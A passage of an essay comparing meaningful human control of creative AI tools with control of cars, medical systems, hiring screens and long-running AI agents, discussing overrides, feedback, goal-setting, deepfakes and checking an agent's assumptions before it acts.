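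An override is also useful, as long as people can use it in time. Modern aircraft have collision avoidance systems that act when two planes come dangerously close. Pilots can override them, but in a split-second emergency the rule is normally to let the system act. A performer may likewise have too little time to use a kill switch. In cases like these, people have to exercise some of their control in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for example, that if an automated car can't deal safely with cyclists, separate lanes could keep it under meaningful control.

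Other features of creative work are much harder to transfer. Mistakes in creative work usually do little harm, so a musician can discover the limits of an instrument by playing hundreds of bad notes. Hospital staff shouldn't learn the limits of a medical system by harming patients. Simulators help, but people then learn how the system behaves in the simulator, which may differ from the real situation in ways nobody anticipated.

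A musician can also usually hear a mistake at once, but someone who uses an AI system to screen job applications may never find out which good candidates it rejected. A strictness slider could update the shortlist immediately, and the shortlist might look reasonable at every setting, but this fast feedback would not show which rejections were mistakes. To find those, the person would have to examine a sample of the rejected applications or follow up on what happened to the candidates.

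The most important difference is who sets the goal. An artist who likes an accidental sound can decide to make it the piece, and Akten's condition of intent explicitly allows for goals that appear along the way. A driver who hits a cyclist can't justify it by changing the goal of the trip. Other people have claims on the outcome, so the driver's wishes are not the only relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car should follow the traffic rules society has set, and possibly not a driver's personal interpretation of them.

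*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a stricter argument, that a system is under meaningful control only if it responds to the reasons that ought to count, and not just to whatever its user happens to want. This requirement is sensible for a system that allocates hospital beds, but it would be odd for most abstract music, where what the performer wants is nearly all that matters.

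Creative tools can cross that line as well. Akten mentions deepfakes, realistic fabricated pictures or videos of people, as a growing concern outside the scope of the thesis. A person who steers a politician's generated face with sliders may have all the intent, predictability and expression that Akten describes. The result would also be traceable to its maker in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, but that does not protect the politician or the voters. Better control over the tool could make the deception more convincing.

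AI agents that carry out long tasks pose the opposite problem, since users are often absent while the agents work. Watching every step would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent, but an agent can follow each instruction correctly and still miss the reason for the task. The most similar creative tool is probably Wang and Pushkarna's program, which shows its assumptions before it generates anything. A user could check an agent's assumptions in the same way before letting it send emails or spend money. This would catch only the assumptions the agent displays, so the user would still need a way to stop it, and somebody would still have to inspect the finished work.
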